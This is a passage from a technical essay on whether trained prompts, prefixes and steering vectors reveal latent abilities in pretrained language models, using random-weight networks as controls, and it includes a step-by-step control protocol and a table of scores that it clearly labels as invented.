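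The proof starts from a small network that approximates the function. If the random hidden layer is large enough, it almost certainly contains a near-copy of each of the small network's neurons. The biases of these near-copies can be set to match the originals, and every other neuron can get a bias so low that it never activates. For inputs between 0 and 1, for example, a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(2x+b)$ is active above $x = 0.5$ if $b = -1$ and stays off if $b = -2$. The biases therefore select a useful part of the random network, much as pruning does.

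The proof requires an enormous width, but the experiments needed far less. Williams and colleagues used one random network with 32,000 hidden neurons for seven image-classification tasks, training a separate set of biases for each. It performed about as well as a fully trained network of the same size on most tasks, and clearly worse on only one, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Each task used 32,000 trained biases, compared with about 25 million trained parameters in the fully trained network. Since all seven tasks shared the same weights, only the biases could determine which set of characters or objects the network recognized.

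Constant shifts made a randomly initialized network perform useful tasks, even though its weights contained no learned features to amplify. The working assumption that steering vectors amplify learned features therefore does not hold for constant shifts in general.

However, the theorem does not carry over directly to steering vectors in a transformer. Williams and colleagues could set every neuron's bias separately. A steering vector has one number per entry in the residual stream, and a feed-forward layer usually has about four times as many neurons as that, so with random weights one vector can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of neurons pushed up and down. Layer normalization also rescales the shift by an amount that depends on the input. The frozen random transformers of Lu and colleagues are closer in architecture, because the trained shifts in their normalization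 layers are also constant vectors. But Lu and colleagues also trained input and output layers, so their scores do not show what the shifts could do alone.

### The premises of the inference

The argument from a gain to a latent ability has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training a small set of vectors raised a pretrained model's score on new examples of a task.
2. The model's weights stayed frozen throughout.
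3. A gain with frozen weights must come from what the model learned in pretraining. *(Results on untrained networks refute this premise.)*
4. Therefore, the pretrained model already had the ability.

The networks in the coin-flip experiment and in Williams and colleagues' image tasks had no pretraining, yet training vectors or biases greatly improved their performance. The third premise is therefore false as a general rule. A particular gain may still depend on pretraining, but showing that it does requires separate evidence.

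A more defensible premise is that training the same parameters on the same data would have produced a much smaller gain without pretraining. A control with random weights can test this. Even if the premise is true, it does not follow that the ability was latent, because pretraining can make a network easier to teach. For example, Li and colleagues' prefix taught pretrained GPT-2 many random word labels but taught a randomly initialized copy hardly any.

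### What small tasks say about language and reasoning

A good defense of the latent-ability claims is that random transformers have succeeded mostly on small algorithmic tasks, at large widths and with few layers, and did poorly at memorization and story writing. Sinii and colleagues used language models with 28 or 32 layers. Success at modular addition is therefore little evidence about whether vectors could produce language, knowledge or long chains of reasoning in a random network.

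The parameter counts support this reply. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the steering vectors' 131,072 parameters amount to roughly one per token. That is too few to encode the meanings and grammar of English along with a method for solving word problems. A randomly initialized copy of the model with trained steering vectors would almost certainly score zero on GSM8K.

The reply shows that gains from prefixes and steering vectors require pretraining, but the vectors might still give a pretrained model a new procedure that works only because the model already handles language.

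A better argument for latent ability is that some gains require very little added information. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with about eight billion parameters to 91 percent accuracy on GSM8K by adjusting 13 numbers. These take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is enough to select a way of answering but too little to hold the knowledge of how to solve the problems, which has to be in the pretrained weights already. However, the method is a very small weight update rather than a prefix or a steering vector, so it slightly changes the network's function. It also worked only with reinforcement learning; training on written solutions took updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to reach the same accuracy.

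*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar pattern across several kinds of tasks. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while closing 95 percent of it took thousands or tens of thousands.

Sinii and colleagues used much larger vectors, with 131,072 numbers in total. If each number held 1.1 bits, the rate Kuratov and colleagues measured for a vector placed at the input, the vectors would hold about 144,000 bits. That is enough for a long list of rules, so the parameter count alone does not rule out that training taught the ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) measures the supplied information directly, using a quantity that is small when training elicits an ability and large when it teaches one. *Bits That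 Count* also measures this information directly, for language models.

### How to run a random-weights control

No experiment has yet combined all the precautions that earlier comparisons suggest. A careful control for a soft prompt, prefix or steering vector would have these steps:

1. Build an untrained copy with the same architecture and tokenizer, using the initialization that the model had before pretraining. Run some inputs through it and check that the activations neither vanish nor explode, and that different tokens still have different vectors in the last layer.
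2. Train the same set of numbers in both networks. If the pretrained model gets one vector per layer, so does the copy, with the same data, loss and number of steps. Limit each vector's length to the same multiple of the typical activation length at its layer, since a vector that is small in one network may overwhelm another.
3. Tune the learning rate separately for each network, with the same number of trials and on separate validation data, because a shared rate can greatly distort the lead of the pretrained one.
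4. Repeat the experiment with at least five sets of random weights and new starting values for the vectors. Report every run, since scores can vary as widely as they did among Elsayed and colleagues' untrained classifiers.
5. Add a network with shuffled pretrained weights, made by randomly rearranging the entries within each weight matrix. This keeps the sizes of the weights and destroys the learned pattern. If it does much better than the ordinary random copy, that copy was probably badly scaled.
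6. Train the same vectors on the pretrained model with random labels. Each item must keep its label in the test data, as in the control tasks for probes. For open-ended tasks, invented content can take the place of random labels, as the fictional faces did for images.
7. Score every network before and after training, on new examples and on inputs longer than those used for tuning, where the untrained coin-flip predictor failed.

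Written instructions and repeated attempts on the unmodified pretrained model are also worth testing, since they require few resources and can reveal a latent ability without any training.

### An example with invented scores

Suppose the task is to sort words in sentences into four grammatical categories, so that guessing gives 25 percent. The scores below are invented.

| Network and labels (invented scores) | Before training the vectors | After | Gain |
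|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, real labels | 30% | 95% | 65 points |
| Random weights, real labels | 25% | 60% | 35 points |
| Shuffled pretrained weights, real labels | 25% | 65% | 40 points |
| Pretrained, random labels | 25% | 70% | 45 points |

The four scores don't determine how much of the pretrained model's gain was latent. Subtracting the random network's 35-point gain from the pretrained model's 65 leaves 30 points, or 46 percent of the gain, but the same scores are consistent with the categories being entirely latent or not latent at all. The pretrained model may have represented all four categories perfectly, so that the vectors only had to attach the right names to them. The categories would then be entirely latent, and the random network's gain would show only that another network can learn some of the labels from scratch. Alternatively, the pretrained model may have had no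 representation of these categories but made individual words and their spellings easy to distinguish. The vectors could then have learned labels for common words and spelling patterns, with none of the categories latent. This would explain why random labels were harder, since they have no spelling patterns to learn.

The supposed share also depends on the scale and the baseline. In log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the pretrained network gains 3.79 and the random one 1.50, so the same subtraction gives 60 percent instead of 46. If accuracy is used with shuffled weights as the baseline, the share is 38 percent.

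The "latent share" also changes with the number of trained vectors. Suppose doubling them raises the random network to 90 percent and the pretrained one to 96. The gains are now 65 and 66 points, and the latent share falls to less than 2 percent, although the pretrained weights have not changed.

The random network's score of 60 percent shows that trained vectors and the architecture can achieve a good deal without pretraining. The score of 70 percent on random labels shows that training the vectors can make the pretrained model give arbitrary labels to many words, so 70 percent on the real labels would not have been evidence that the model represents grammar. The score on the real labels is 25 points higher, which suggests that the real categories follow something the pretrained model represents, whether grammar or just spelling. To distinguish the two, the evaluator could test words whose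 category depends on the sentence, such as "love", or invented words with misleading endings.

### How the control can mislead

An untrained copy may fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability in question, such as its random unembedding, which neither a soft prompt nor a steering vector can change. Zhong and Andreas's random transformer could not do modular addition on new pairs until they trained the unembedding as well.

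To check for this, the evaluator can train a new output layer in both networks, or give the random copy the pretrained model's embedding and unembedding tables, as Heap and colleagues did in one of their versions. Either change gives the random copy something it didn't have in the original experiment, so the evaluator should report these results in addition to those of the plain control.

Optimization can also stall, and with reinforcement learning it may never start. In the method that Sinii and colleagues used, each attempt receives a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and its influence on training is

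$$a_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^N r_j,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts at that problem. If every attempt fails, every $a_i$ is zero and the vectors do not change. An untrained model that picked tokens almost at random from a vocabulary of 128,000 would need about five particular tokens in a row to produce a correct boxed answer. In an attempt of 4,000 tokens, the chance of that is around $10^{-22}$. The control would then give a score of zero whether or not suitable vectors existed.

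Training both networks on written solutions avoids this, because every token provides a training signal. But it can also change the pretrained model's result. When Xu and colleagues trained soft prompts this way on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, average accuracy on MATH was 28.5 percent, below the 32.9 percent the model scored with no prompt. With their reinforcement learning method, it was 42.3 percent. An evaluator should therefore report results from both kinds of training for both networks.

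The scale of the random weights can also prevent learning. Williams and colleagues trained the biases of recurrent networks to generate an oscillating signal. When the random recurrent weights were below a certain size, the networks produced the first peak and then went flat. Fully trained networks with the same number of trained parameters succeeded regardless of the initial size of their weights. A control that used only the smaller random weights would have wrongly suggested that training biases cannot make a random network oscillate.

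An untrained network's success does not prove that the pretrained one had no latent ability, because the two can reach the same score in different ways. A randomly initialized copy might compare each input with stored examples, as in Hsu and Lai's construction, while the pretrained model uses a circuit it learned from text. Success on random weights removes one reason to believe in a latent ability, but other evidence may still support it, such as the pretrained model sometimes solving the task without trained vectors.

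Looking inside the networks can help tell these routes apart. In both their steering vectors' runs and those of models improved by reinforcement learning, Meral and colleagues replaced the information that image positions read from the text during image generation with what the unmodified model would have supplied. On the word-drawing task, the steering vectors kept only 20.5 percent of their gain and the improved model kept 26.4 percent, so both depended mainly on the same connection between text and image. If an evaluator made an equivalent replacement in a pretrained model and its randomly initialized copy, and only one lost its gain, the copy's success would be little evidence of how the pretrained model had solved the task.
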